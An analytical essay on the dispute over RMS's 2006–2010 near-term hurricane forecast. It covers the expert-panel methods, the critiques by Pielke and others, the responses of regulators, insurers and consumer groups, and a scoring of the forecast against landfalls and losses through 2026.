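Five years later, St. John (2010) gave a different picture of the meeting in the Sarasota Herald-Tribune article *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model*, reporting that the four men had met for about four hours on a Saturday in a hotel room. Elsner had expected a scholarly conversation and grew uneasy when he realised that RMS wanted numbers for its software. "We were just winging it," he said. Emanuel recalled being "a little mystified" at the time, and by 2010 he doubted any five-year forecast of major hurricanes. Knutson, however, would have given the same assessment again. Saunders did not respond.

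Elsner and Emanuel were speaking after several quiet seasons at the coast, and hindsight may have influenced their accounts, but RMS's own description supports some of the criticism. Elsner wanted to discuss a fifth question, where the storms would go, and said that the facilitator ruled it out for lack of time. Lonfat and colleagues also report that the meeting had no time for regional questions and that RMS worked out the regional pattern itself. This was a large decision to leave to the company, since a hurricane in Miami costs far more than one on an empty stretch of coast. Elsner's research suggested that activity would shift north towards the Carolinas. According to St. John, RMS assigned most of the increase to Florida, but Lonfat and colleagues report the largest increases on Florida's east coast and from Georgia to North Carolina.

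The two accounts also conflict on how closely the scientists agreed. St. John wrote that the four estimates had only one thing in common, which was that they were above the historical average. That is hard to reconcile with RMS's spread of 5% to 10%. The RMS figures may describe how much each expert's own answers varied, rather than how much the experts differed from one another.

Both sides agree that the scientists knew little about the commercial use of their numbers. Hemant Shah, the chief executive of RMS, presented this as a safeguard in a letter to the newspaper, which Pielke (2010) reprinted in *RMS Responds to the Sarasota Herald-Tribune*. Experts who don't know who gains from a higher number have no reason to bias theirs, but they may also give it too casually if they don't know that it will affect insurance prices. RMS could have explained that one rate would feed directly into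 loss estimates and still not discussed which of its clients would profit.

The accounts also give different sizes for the same increase. RMS reported a 35% rise in major landfalls and St. John reported 45%, mostly because they started from different long-term rates. The experts chose the forecast of 0.9 major landfalls a year directly, so the percentage rise depends on the historical rate used for comparison. RMS's long-term rate of 0.66 gives a rise of 36%, and St. John's 0.63 gives 43%. Rounding may explain the rest. NOAA's lists give 0.60 a year for 1901 to 2005, which would make the rise 50%. St. John also applied the 45% to Floridians on the Atlantic coast, where RMS had raised rates by more than the national average.

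### From estimating rates to weighting models

RMS convened a second panel in October 2006. Emanuel, Knutson and Saunders returned, but Elsner did not. Suzana Camargo, John Knaff, James Kossin and Frédéric Vitart joined, adding expertise in seasonal forecasting, El Niño and data quality. The panel met for a whole day and covered the regional questions. RMS also presented statistical models it had built since the first meeting, some using sea temperatures and others using only past storm counts.

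The second panel's results were within 1–2% of the first's on most measures. An RMS director said in Insurance Journal's *Modeler RMS Reaffirms Hurricane Loss Projections Through 2011* (2006) that the experts expected the next five years to be very similar to the original projection. Three of the seven experts had helped make that projection, and the storm record had grown by only one season, so the second panel was a weak test of the first panel's results.

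By 2007 the experts' task had changed. *Interannual Predictions of Landfalling Atlantic Hurricanes* (2008) describes two steps, in which RMS built a large number of models and a group of hurricane experts then weighted their predictions. The forecast was therefore a weighted average,

F = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the landfall rate that one model predicts, each w is the share of the weight that the experts give it, and the shares add up to 1. The experts controlled the weights, and RMS controlled the list of models. An independent moderator ran the sessions from that year.

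The British statistician Tony O'Hagan moderated the 2008 meeting in Miami, where seven experts each distributed 30 plastic chips among 39 models. Their choices lowered the estimated rate of major landfalls from 0.9 to 0.8 a year. St. John described this as a drop of a third in the risk, but the rate fell by only 11%. The increase over the long-term rate, which St. John put at 0.63, fell by slightly more than a third, from 0.27 to 0.17.

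The 2005 panel mixed two averages and gave probabilities for landfall rates, and the weighting of models began later. At least one later history of the dispute says the panel weighted 13 drivers of hurricane activity, such as El Niño and wind shear, in repeated rounds, but Lonfat and colleagues describe no such procedure. The number 13 may come from the method RMS adopted after it gave up the panels. RMS skipped its expert review in 2009, and by late 2010 it had removed the human element, according to one of its vice presidents.

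*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* reconstructs the later method as a weighted average of 13 models. Two basic models predict landfalls, one from past landfalls and the other from Atlantic storms and a rate for converting them to landfalls. Each can include or omit sea temperatures in the Pacific and Indian Oceans, which makes four models. Each of the four has a plain version, a version that allows for a return to a quiet phase, and a version that assumes no return, which makes twelve. The thirteenth is the long-term rate. RMS weights the models by how well they would have predicted successive five-year periods over the past 50 years.

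That method still depends on judgment, because someone has to choose the models and the rule for scoring them. Fifty years contain only ten separate five-year periods, so the scores rest on little data, and different scoring rules can favour different models.

### Pielke's random weights

Pielke, who had peer-reviewed the RMS paper on the first panel, sat on the 2008 panel. After the meeting, he replaced the experts' choices with random numbers, got nearly the same forecast, and concluded that a group of monkeys would have done as well. St. John reported that a second panellist, the climatologist Judith Curry, had no confidence in any of the models.

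Averaging explains Pielke's result. Seven experts place 30 chips each, or 210 in total. If every chip lands on a model at random, the forecast will be close to the plain average of all the models. Its standard deviation will be the models' standard deviation divided by the square root of 210, which is about 14.5. If the 39 models are spread evenly over the 51 percentage points between the lowest and highest of the 20 that RMS researchers had published, their standard deviation is about 15 points, so the forecast will typically vary by only about one point. Even if people place chips in stacks of five, it will vary by about 2.3 points.

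Experts can move the forecast away from the plain average only if, as a group, they favour models that predict high rates or ones that predict low rates. In 2008 they evidently did neither to any great extent, perhaps because they had no useful information about which models were better, or because they had strong views that cancelled out. Pielke's test cannot separate these explanations. It shows that the list of models largely determined the number, but not that 0.8 was wrong. RMS said the experts were free to choose the long-term average, but Pielke recalled strong encouragement not to, and thought the list as a whole was "biased upwards".

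This undermines one of Shah's main arguments. Shah wrote that RMS had consulted 17 leading experts over the years and that the forecasts had stayed "remarkably consistent" even as the experts and models changed. Pielke replied that the procedure would produce consistent forecasts whoever took part. His reply applies less well to the 2005 and 2006 panels, which did not work by weighting a list of models, but those two panels shared members and data.

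Pielke (2009) notes in *Evaluation of RMS Hurricane Damage Forecast 2006-2010* that the elicitor answered his criticism publicly, though not on behalf of RMS. The exercise can be defended on the grounds that equal weights are reasonable when nobody can tell which models are best, and that a panel ending up near equal weights has at least confirmed that no model stands out. On that defence, RMS should have presented the forecast as the average of its own models. Pielke also objected that many RMS clients stood to gain from a higher forecast, and called the process "questionable atmospheric science and plain old bad social science".

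### The procedure for earthquakes

Lonfat and colleagues cite a stricter procedure for such panels. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published it in 1997 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, after studies of earthquake risk at the same nuclear plants had produced very different results. SSHAC set out four levels of study. At the simplest, one analyst reviews the literature and weighs the competing views. At the most demanding, a panel of experts holds several workshops, questions scientists who defend particular theories, and revises its judgments, while independent reviewers follow the work from the start.

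SSHAC's central rule requires experts to represent the whole range of views that informed specialists would hold after studying the same evidence, including views the experts themselves reject. RMS instead asked each of four scientists for a personal forecast and averaged the answers. That average represents the wider field only if the four are a fair sample of it.

Lonfat and colleagues describe the goal in SSHAC's terms, as a distribution of interpretations and "definitively not" a consensus on a model. Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat had earlier described the objective as "a set of group decisions" in a conference paper, *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period*. St. John reported that RMS defended the new rate as a "scientific consensus". The published principles call for an independent facilitator, but RMS supplied the mediator in 2005.

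The four scientists' views on the Atlantic as a whole were probably typical, since most researchers expected the busy period to continue. But researchers disagreed about landfalls, and nobody on the panel took Pielke's side. A wider panel could have changed the estimated rate as well as the range around it. If, for example, a quarter of informed specialists thought major landfalls would stay at 0.66 a year and the rest expected 0.9, the average would be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.66 = 0.84, which is 27% above the long-term rate instead of 36%.

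Experts' views also change as evidence comes in. Resilience Alliance's *Hurricanes, Risk Models, and Insurance* quotes Pielke's 2006 argument that four scientists were unlikely to represent the research community's views, or even their own later views, for five years. RMS's yearly reviews partly addressed this objection.

### Scoring the experts

Neither RMS nor SSHAC tested whether the experts were good at giving probabilities. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that does, called the Classical Model. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), it treats experts as statistical hypotheses and evaluates them on calibration questions, which come from their own field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, that the truth lies below each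 one. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into the four intervals these values create.

The first score measures how far the expert's actual shares depart from those four. If s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares over N questions and p₁ to p₄ the ideal ones, the departure is

I = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty interval counts as zero. For an accurate expert, 2 × N × I approximately follows a known distribution, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the chance that an accurate expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

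For example, two experts each answer ten questions. The first gives narrow ranges, and the four intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 of the true answers. Then I is 0.75, 2NI is 15.0 and the accuracy score is about 0.002. The second gives wider ranges, with counts of 1, 4, 5 and 0, so I is 0.075, 2NI is 1.5 and the accuracy score is about 0.68. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert who always gives very wide ones is accurate but not useful. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the analyst can set it to zero for anyone whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff. Accuracy scores differ by much larger factors than narrowness scores, so overconfident experts get almost no weight.

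One of the averaging schemes that RMS tried in 2005 instead gave more weight to experts whose answers had a smaller spread. It would have favoured the overconfident expert in this example, but in 2005 all the schemes gave similar results.

The choice of weights can matter a lot in other fields. The volcanologist Willy Aspinall used Cooke's method in 2003 to estimate how quickly old earth dams in Britain would fail once they started to leak. Overcoming Bias' *Weighing Scientists* reports that equal weights gave 6.5 days, while weighting experts by their performance on eleven questions with known answers gave 70 days. Cooke and colleagues compared the two approaches over 49 studies and found that weighting by performance generally did better.

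Scoring the experts would probably not have changed the 2005 figure for major hurricanes much, because their answers were close together and weighting them differently would have had little effect on the average. But it could have shown that a range was too narrow. Cooke's method scores ranges, so it would also have required the experts to state their uncertainty about a rate that RMS reduced to one number.

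Writing questions to test the experts would have been the difficult part. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* contrasts panels of about ten specialists with forecasting tournaments such as the Good Judgment Project, which started with more than 3,000 people and kept the top 2% as "superforecasters". Tournaments can select people this way because they ask about news events whose outcomes soon become known, whereas a five-year hurricane forecast can be checked only once every five years. Questions about past storms could be scored at once, but hurricane specialists already know much of the record. Such questions would also test knowledge of the older conditions, and someone who describes those conditions well may still misjudge what follows a change.

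Questions about the coming season would have been closer to what RMS needed to know. The panels met every October from 2005 to 2008, so RMS could have asked each member for ranges on the next year's storms, such as the number of major hurricanes in the Atlantic and the share reaching the coast, and scored the answers at the following meeting. Four questions a season for three seasons would have produced twelve answers from each member, slightly more than Aspinall had for the dams. These would have been less informative than answers to twelve unrelated questions, because one El Niño can affect every count in a season.

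## How regulators, insurers, rivals and consumer groups responded

RMS announced its five-year forecast on March 23, 2006, about two months before releasing the model that contained it. According to Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006), the company expected average yearly insured losses on the Gulf Coast and in Florida and the Southeast to be 40% higher than the long-term record implied, and those in the Mid-Atlantic and Northeast to be 25–30% higher. Shah, the chief executive, called this a "clear, unambiguous position" on how clients should manage their risks.

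The southern figure exceeds the 36% rise in major landfalls nationwide, probably because RMS had assigned some of the largest increases to the southern Atlantic coast. The same update changed how the model estimated damage and the extra costs that follow a large disaster, such as those caused by shortages of building materials. *Insurers' computer models deeply flawed* (St. John, 2010) reported that these extra costs raised premiums for some Florida businesses more than the storm forecast did.

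### Reinsurers and rating agencies moved first

Part of the market had acted before the announcement. St. John found that A.M. Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, adopted the five-year forecast in December 2005. Reinsurers raised their own loss estimates by 30–40% about six months before RMS finished the model. Executives' comments on earnings calls indicate that at least six reinsurers were using the new numbers to price contracts by January 2006.

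Reinsurers had reasons to think the old models underestimated the risk. The Bermuda reinsurers that covered most of Florida's risk had lost $2.1 billion in 2005. *The Prediction Racket*, Weinkle's 2013 dissertation on Florida's insurance politics, quotes the reinsurer Munich Re as having "no doubt" that the models needed adjusting.

But reinsurance prices rose by much more than the forecast did. St. John's newspaper series, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Paige St. John* (2011) reprints, put the average price of $100 of cover in Florida at $9.90 before the increases and $20 after them. If the price had followed a 40% rise in expected losses, it would have reached $13.86, so the forecast directly accounts for about $4 of the $10 increase. Reinsurers caused some of the rest by selling less cover than they could have. The chairman of Axis Capital told investors, "We held back capacity", and the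 head of Aspen Re called waiting for higher prices "a good tactic". Executives have reason to sound shrewd to investors, but they had no obvious reason to claim falsely that they had restricted supply. The forecast may also have raised the price indirectly, because it increased the amount of cover that insurers needed.

### The $82 billion gap

A.M. Best tested each insurer by simulating two hurricanes in a row, each causing a loss with a modeled 1% chance in any year. A higher storm rate makes this test harder. If every kind of hurricane becomes 36% more frequent, a loss that had a 1% yearly chance now has a chance of about 1.36%. The test then uses a larger loss, which would have occurred about once in 136 years under the old rate.

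St. John reported, citing a confidential RMS presentation, that the new model raised the expected cost of a major hurricane by $55 billion. Under A.M. Best's test, the industry would then need another $82 billion to remain solvent. St. John did not explain how the first figure led to the second. A higher frequency alone would not change the cost of any given hurricane, so the $55 billion probably refers to the 100-year loss or includes the model's other changes.

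The $82 billion was capital that insurers would have to hold, or replace by buying reinsurance or dropping customers. It was not a loss or a yearly expense. Weinkle describes it as an immediate increase in the cost of reinsurance, but that cannot be right, because Florida's insurers paid a little over $4 billion for reinsurance in 2009, after prices had risen. Capital does have a yearly cost, because investors expect a return, and St. John reported that they wanted between the mid-teens and the high twenties in percent for taking on hurricane risk. At 15%, raising the full $82 billion would have cost policyholders about $12 billion a year, minus whatever insurers earned on the money while they held it.

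### The consumer groups' complaint

Four days after the announcement, the Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Economic Justice wrote to the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. They warned of "unjustified increases" in the cost of home insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *Critics allege wind modelers following politics over science* (2006). After Hurricane Andrew, insurers had told consumers that the models would keep prices stable because the simulations already allowed for the bad years, according to the federation's *Consumer Groups Press States to Take Action on Unfair Insurance Rating Practices* (2006). J. Robert Hunter, the federation's insurance director, had been the Texas insurance commissioner in the 1990s, and in his Senate testimony that June, *The McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2006), he recalled receiving this promise himself.

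PropertyCasualty360's *Correction on CFA Modeling Position* (2006) explained that Hunter objected to replacing a long-term average with a five-year one. The federation did not object to the models themselves. By Hunter's account, insurers had promised that busy periods would not raise prices and that quiet periods would not lower them.

That arrangement is fair if insurers collect a surplus in quiet decades and spend it in busy ones. But insurers adopted the models only after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and the busy period began about three years later. In the quiet decades before then, competition had pushed the catastrophe part of premiums towards zero, as Clark described in 1986, so insurers entered the busy period without that surplus.

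Hunter's worry that insurers would change the method only when it raised prices also has some support. When the 2008 panel lowered the forecast for major landfalls, RMS at first described the result as "consistent" with earlier ones. RMS gave clients the lower numbers in a confidential report in April 2009, too late for many of that year's reinsurance contracts. An RMS vice president denied that the company had promoted the increase while playing down the decrease. But John DeMartini, a reinsurance broker, told St. John that many firms had been quick to adopt the near-term model when it raised loss estimates and then disregarded the reduction.

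The groups also accused RMS of helping insurers collude. Hunter's best evidence was RMS's own statement that it had asked insurers and other users of the model what period it should cover. This shows that clients helped choose a five-year period, but not that they chose the rate. But after the 2005 season, anyone in the industry could guess that a five-year forecast would be above the long-term average. RMS called the groups' account "a misrepresentation", and in Claims Journal's *RMS Defends ‘Near Term’ Hurricane Model, Denies Collusion* (2007) it cited widespread agreement among researchers that storms had increased since 1995. The groups had asked regulators to subpoena records of RMS's contacts with insurers, and without those records the charge of collusion remains an inference.

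The groups complained again a year later. In the Consumer Federation of America's *State Insurance Regulators Fail to Protect Consumers from Excessive Property Insurance Rates* (2007), Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice said the adjustment "doubles loss projections". That exaggerates the RMS increases, which averaged 25–40% depending on the region, although Hunter said the near-term models had raised projected losses by up to 90% in some areas.

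### Florida's review

RMS explained its method to the Florida Commission in July 2006 and submitted the five-year version of its model for approval. The Commission's team of specialist reviewers concluded that the model did not meet the standards. In May 2007, RMS withdrew it instead of asking for a second visit from the team or defending it before the full Commission. PropertyCasualty360's *Fla. OKs EQECAT, AIR, Delays RMS 6.0 Model* (2007) reported that the Commission approved models from both of those rivals that month. In June, the Commission approved an RMS version that used the average since 1900. Weinkle describes the outcome as a rejection, but the Commission never voted on the five-year version.

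The two sides explained the failure differently. RMS said the team could not verify the model against standards on the use of landfall data since 1900. Howard Eagelfeld, a member of the Commission, told Claims Journal (2007) that no absolute rule excluded a five-year model, but that the team couldn't confirm that the expert panel was "an acceptable technique". He also mentioned concerns about how RMS had selected its scientists, what it had asked them, and its use of years with warm seas. A draft of the team's report, obtained by St. John, supports his account. The reviewers found that the model failed tests of credibility and bias, and asked why RMS had invited so few scientists.

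Robert Hartwig, chief economist of the industry's Insurance Information Institute, blamed politics and accused Florida of "wholesale denial over hurricanes". But St. John reported that in the same period the Commission approved a larger allowance for demand surge (the rise in repair costs after a big storm), which also increases premiums. A panel that simply wanted lower premiums would have had reason to reject that as well.

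Hartwig's charge fits elected officials and the state's insurance regulator better. In 2006 Citizens Property Insurance, the state-run insurer for people who cannot find private coverage, asked to raise homeowners' rates by 25.9% in Monroe County, which includes the Florida Keys. Kevin McCarty, the insurance commissioner, ordered a 32.2% cut instead. According to Weinkle, McCarty's office justified the decision with a new model that the state had paid universities to build. As of May 2007, the Commission had not certified that model either.

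The Commission's approval also left much uncertainty about losses. Weinkle points out that the Commission counted a model as accurate if it met the Commission's own standards. Under the 2009 standards, the approved models' uncertainty ranges for the 100-year loss on one set of properties ran from $18 billion to $146 billion. The top figure is about eight times the bottom one, whereas the dispute over the five-year forecast concerned a 40% difference.

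### Rival modellers

Clark, who was still chief executive of AIR, urged A.M. Best not to require a model "based on theories". AIR nevertheless released its own near-term model in 2006, with the same overall increase as RMS's, while telling clients that it considered only the long-term version credible. EQECAT also released one. In an article that the Society of Actuaries (2009) published, Clark compared how far each firm's near-term model raised average annual losses across the country:

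| Year | RMS | AIR | EQECAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 40% | 40% | 36% |
| 2007 | 40% | 16% | 35% |
| 2008 | 40% | 16% | 37% |

The firms' close agreement in 2006 was weak evidence that the increase was right, because they drew on the same storm record and two members of the RMS panel, Emanuel and Elsner, had reviewed AIR's method.

AIR's first near-term model forecast sea temperatures for the next five years and converted them into hurricane risk. In 2007, AIR dropped the temperature forecast and renamed the product a "Warm SST Conditioned Catalog" (SST stands for sea surface temperature). The new version was a conditional forecast. It estimated the losses to expect in a typical year with a warm Atlantic, and users had to judge how likely such a year was. If this was the only change, the temperature forecast had accounted for 24 of the original 40 percentage points.

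AIR's objections carried weight because the firm sold to the same kinds of clients as RMS, and a lower estimate gave those clients less support for raising rates. But AIR competed with RMS and so had a reason to cast doubt on it. When AIR's David LaLonde wrote that the long-term model "remains the most credible", he was also defending AIR's main product.

### State bans and the insurers in between

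Other states besides Florida resisted the near-term models that RMS proposed after Katrina. Claims Journal reported in 2007 that Georgia had also rejected them. The South Carolina Department of Insurance's *Bulletin 2014-03* (2014) bars insurers from using "short-term", "near-term", "medium-term" and "warm phase" versions to set rates. The ban predates the bulletin, which lists it among existing requirements that would continue, although people often date it to 2014. The bulletin also bars insurers from basing a rate solely on their past hurricane claims, the method that had failed before Andrew.

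The bans applied to the forecast, not to RMS itself. In 2016 Insurance Journal reported that South Carolina had approved the latest RMS model for home insurance filings, so it could be used in all three states that require such approval (Florida, Louisiana and South Carolina). The same release included a new medium-term forecast running through 2018.

These rules did not bind reinsurers, and a survey by Bermuda officials found that the RMS near-term model was the most used there. Primary insurers, which sell directly to households, had to pay reinsurance prices that reflected the higher hurricane forecast while filing their own rates under the lower one. Weinkle cites a Florida legislative report that 52 of the state's 167 property insurers had asked for rate increases of more than 25%, mainly because of reinsurance costs and higher expected hurricane losses. Among 70 Florida-only insurers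 that St. John analysed, the share of homeowners' premiums spent on reinsurance rose from 37% in 2004 to 64% in 2009, so homeowners paid indirectly for the higher forecast.

Some insurers also raised their own loss estimates. State Farm included a $1.5 billion "frequency adjustment" in its potential losses, which St. John linked to a 47% rate increase. Allstate raised the results of its long-term model by 41% for the "climate cycle" and mentioned this only briefly in a filing of about 4,000 pages. These filings are strong evidence of what the companies assumed but weaker evidence of the actual risk, because insurers write them to win rate increases. In 2008 a judge found that State Farm had not shown its rate was justified.

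### Accuracy and conflicts of interest

Critics often combined two complaints that need different evidence. One was that the forecast was wrong, which the storms of the following years could help to test. The other was that a firm with paying clients should not set the number at all. This complaint would apply even to an accurate forecast, because outsiders could not easily tell whether RMS had chosen it for its accuracy or its appeal to customers. An independent body using the same four scientists would have avoided this conflict of interest and might have produced the same number.

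Pielke argued separately that nobody had shown skill in such forecasts and that RMS had at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. Large insurers and reinsurers paid RMS $1 million or more a year. Weinkle (2020) argues in *Experts, regulatory capture, and the “governor's dilemma”* that the industry's influence extends to directing, funding and validating the science of hurricane risk. Regulators who leave this work to industry lose control over how society understands the risk, but they may slow the research down if they control it too closely.

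Insurers had reasons to want both high and low loss estimates. A high estimate helps an insurer justify a rate increase. Florida regulators obtained an Allstate presentation describing a "Plan B", under which the company would switch to a model version with higher estimated losses if its usual model did not support an increase. Allstate's lawyers replied that it had planned to adopt that version anyway and that only the timing was in question. But when the same insurer buys reinsurance, a low estimate helps it argue for a lower price. An underwriter trying to sell more policies also has reason to prefer a low estimate, because each policy then seems to need less capital. The broker Aon advertised help in choosing the models that would "deliver the optimum results for your portfolio". State Farm was on both sides of the market because it had invested $200 million in DaVinci, a Bermuda reinsurer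 that sold cover to Florida insurers.

The critics had interests too. Pielke supervised Weinkle's dissertation, and ICAT Managers, an insurance company, helped pay for its last year. The consumer groups existed to argue for lower prices. These interests do not make anyone's argument wrong, but they are a reason to check every side's figures.

### Prices as signals of current risk

RMS's main defence was that insurance prices should reflect the risk people face now. Shah asked, "How are you going to incent people to mitigate their homes" without the right signal of the danger? In PropertyCasualty360's *Consumer Groups Bash Hurricane Models* (2007), RMS argued that a static view of risk drew attention away from measures that reduce damage.

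This is a good argument for a one-year policy if the forecast is accurate. It is weaker for decisions about where and how to build, because a house lasts much longer than five years. Suppose that major landfalls run at 0.9 a year for 15 years, the upper end of the period over which the 2005 panel was confident of high activity, and then return to 0.66. The average over a house's first 50 years is

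(15 × 0.9 + 35 × 0.66) / 50 = 0.73

or 11% above the long-term rate instead of 36%. A builder who relied on the five-year price would overestimate the lifetime risk, unless warming seas kept the rate high.

The signal also reached homeowners in a distorted form. St. John found that several insurers had applied for rate increases using models that left out roof shape or storm shutters, so their loss estimates gave owners no credit for making a house safer. Insurers can still encourage people to reduce risk, but *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026), a law review article, finds that they also worsen and redistribute climate risk.

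### Who should bear the cost

The dispute may have been more about who should pay for a higher estimate than about storms. If so, each party's position would depend on what it stood to pay or gain, and better evidence about hurricanes would change few minds. Reinsurers and consumer groups largely fit this pattern. Reinsurers raised prices before the new model existed, and much of the market ignored the lower 2008 forecast. McCarty defended the rate cuts partly on the grounds that many Floridians were struggling to pay. South Carolina's ban covers near-term versions regardless of how well they perform.

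Financial interest explains the positions of the modellers and technical reviewers less well. AIR cut its estimate by more than half, although higher estimates were in demand. The Commission's reviewers objected to specific steps in the RMS method but accepted other changes that raised premiums. Emanuel, who had no evident stake in Florida's premiums, also came to doubt five-year forecasts. Cost explains much of why the fight was so intense, but the scientific objections would have been just as strong if the panel had forecast fewer storms.

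Weinkle goes further and argues that these models serve only as political tools in rate-setting, because nobody can judge their scientific quality. This overstates the case, since reviewers found faults in how RMS had produced its five-year rate even though nobody could quickly verify the rate itself. Weinkle is right, however, that someone has to choose whether to risk a rate so high that it overcharges homeowners or so low that it leaves insurers short of money when a storm comes.

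To illustrate this, Weinkle compared 82 past Florida losses, adjusted to present-day conditions, with the average annual loss from four sources. The historical average was higher than 68% of the losses, and the estimate from a Commission-approved model was higher than 84%. Weinkle treats these as cases in which policyholders pay too much, but the percentages cannot show whether a premium is too high, because a correct average will exceed most losses when a few are very large. In Verisk's ten-year example, described earlier, the exact average is higher than the losses in seven of the ten years, and an insurer that charged it would only break even.

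Homeowners still pay for storm losses when rates are kept low. In a policy brief that RMS helped sponsor, Medders and Nicholson concluded that Florida's interventions had held down prices and shifted costs from some policyholders to others. Five Florida insurers failed after the 2004 and 2005 storms, and consumers across the state paid nearly $900 million to cover the claims.

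## What the storms of 2006 to 2026 showed

No hurricane struck the United States coast in 2006, the first season the RMS forecast covered. No major hurricane made landfall there between Wilma in October 2005 and Harvey in August 2017. Ten major hurricanes then made landfall in the eight seasons from 2017 to 2024.

### The landfall record

| Seasons | Hurricanes | Major hurricanes | Names of the major ones |
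|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 4 | 0 | |
| 2011–2016 | 6 | 0 | |
| 2017–2024 | 22 | 10 | Harvey, Irma, Michael, Laura, Zeta, Ida, Ian, Idalia, Helene, Milton |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | |
| 2026 | 1 | 0 | |
| All 21 seasons | 33 | 10 | |

The counts to 2025 come from NOAA's *North Atlantic Hurricane Basin (1851-2025)*, with two corrections. That table lists Irma as category 1 and Milton as category 2, but NOAA's *Most Intense (3, 4, 5) Continental United States Hurricanes* lists Irma as category 4, and *Hurricane Milton* (Beven, Alaka and Fritz, 2025) lists Milton as category 3 when it reached Florida. The totals include Sandy in 2012 and Matthew in 2016, which brought hurricane-force winds to the coast, although NOAA does not class either as a direct hurricane landfall. Neither was a major hurricane at the coast, so leaving them out would not change the count of major hurricanes, which matters most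 here.

In 2025 the United States had its first season without a hurricane landfall since 2015, according to NOAA's *2025 Atlantic Season Summary*, even though three Atlantic storms reached category 5. A very strong El Niño held the Atlantic to a single hurricane in 2026, Isaias, whose winds peaked at 120 miles per hour, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). Isaias had weakened to category 2 when it came ashore near Destin, Florida, on October 9, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). It therefore does not count as a major landfall unless a later review raises its category, as happened with Andrew.

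From 2006 to 2026, an average of 1.57 hurricanes a year hit the coast, 0.48 of them major. The averages for 1900 to 2005, from the same NOAA table, were 1.72 and 0.61.

### Scoring the first forecast

RMS forecast 2.1 hurricane landfalls a year for 2006 to 2010, 0.9 of them major, or 10.5 landfalls and 4.5 major ones over the five seasons. The long-term rate that RMS had replaced gives 8.5 and 3.3. Four hurricanes made landfall, none of them major, so both estimates were too high, and the RMS forecast missed by more.

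Under the Poisson formula, the chance of no major landfall in five years is e^(−5 × rate). That is e^(−3.3), or 3.7%, at the long-term rate of 0.66 a year, and e^(−4.5), or 1.1%, at the forecast rate of 0.90. The outcome was therefore 3.3 times as likely at the long-term rate, and this likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours that rate over the forecast one. The ratio rises to about 4 if we either add the four weaker landfalls or replace the RMS long-term figure of 0.66 with NOAA's 0.61.

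Those odds should change people's views modestly. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 2006 should have been 77% sure of the long-term rate by the end of 2010. Someone who began 90% sure of the RMS rate should still have been 73% sure of it.

The outcome was also unlikely under the long-term rate. Five empty seasons would have had an 8% chance at a rate of 0.5 a year, the average of the quiet decades from 1970 to 1994. That is a better fit than either the forecast or the long-term rate, but few people in the dispute proposed adopting it. If five quiet years are too few to justify cutting the rate to 0.5, they are also too few for critics of the forecast to treat as proof that the long-term rate of 0.66 was right.

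After three seasons, Pielke calculated that the forecast could beat the historical average only if 2009 and 2010 brought seven hurricane landfalls, five of them major. Six landfalls, four of them major, would in fact have been enough, but neither year brought any.

### What the losses added

Karen Clark, who had left AIR and founded the consultancy Karen Clark & Company, compared the near-term models with insured losses in three reports. She assumed a long-term average of $10 billion a year and raised it by the percentage each firm had announced. Insurance Journal's *Forecast Pioneer Clark Says Short-Term Hurricane Models Overstate Losses* (2008) gives the results for the first three seasons, and Artemis's *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co* gives them for all five.

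| Cumulative insured losses, $ billion | AIR | EQECAT | RMS | Long-term average | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 30 | 13.3 |
| 2006–2010 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 50 | 15.2 |

The RMS model overshot by $52 billion over five years. But the long-term average overshot by $35 billion, so about two-thirds of the RMS error would have occurred without the near-term adjustment. The comparison fairly shows only that the adjustment made a large error larger.

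Losses are also a weaker test than the number of storms, because a few storms cause most of the losses. Clark pointed out in her 2008 report that one more Katrina in the next two years would have brought losses up to the highest forecast. When a single storm can reverse the result, the test reveals little about the average rate. Clark accepted that it was "too early to make definitive conclusions", but in her second report she concluded that near-term projections were not credible enough for setting prices or solvency standards, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2010). The size of the uncertainty would support that conclusion even if the five seasons had been busy.

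Clark's firm sold insurers advice on catastrophe risk, so it stood to gain from doubts about the modellers' numbers. AIR Worldwide had a more direct interest because it sold a rival model. In *A Retrospective on 10 Years of Modeling Hurricane Risk* (2015), AIR found an average of 0.89 landfalls a year from 2006 to 2014, and insured losses of $4.7 billion a year after adjusting for growth in property. It called the near-term models of 2006 "an overreaction".

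AIR's own long-term model did badly by the same measure. It predicted 1.7 landfalls and $13.7 billion in losses a year, nearly twice as many storms and three times the losses as actually occurred. AIR sensibly declined to conclude that the country had entered a period of low risk, and it conceded that ten years were too few to settle the question.

AIR was less even-handed in choosing its dates. It scored its competitors from 2006, when the quiet years began, but counted from 1995 to show that its own two catalogues of simulated storms had done well. The longer period included the 2004 and 2005 seasons, which AIR had already used to build the catalogues, so agreement with them was partly guaranteed.

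### The modellers' replies

RMS had argued from the start that a few seasons could not refute its forecast. In December 2007 its researcher Robert Muir-Wood, who helped write the published account of the first panel, wrote to Pielke that nobody could draw a scientific conclusion from two years without hurricane losses. He added that average losses over the past five years were still well above the long-term average. Pielke (2007) printed the letter in *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation* and asked whether RMS stood by its forecast that total losses for 2006 to 2010 would be 40% above average.

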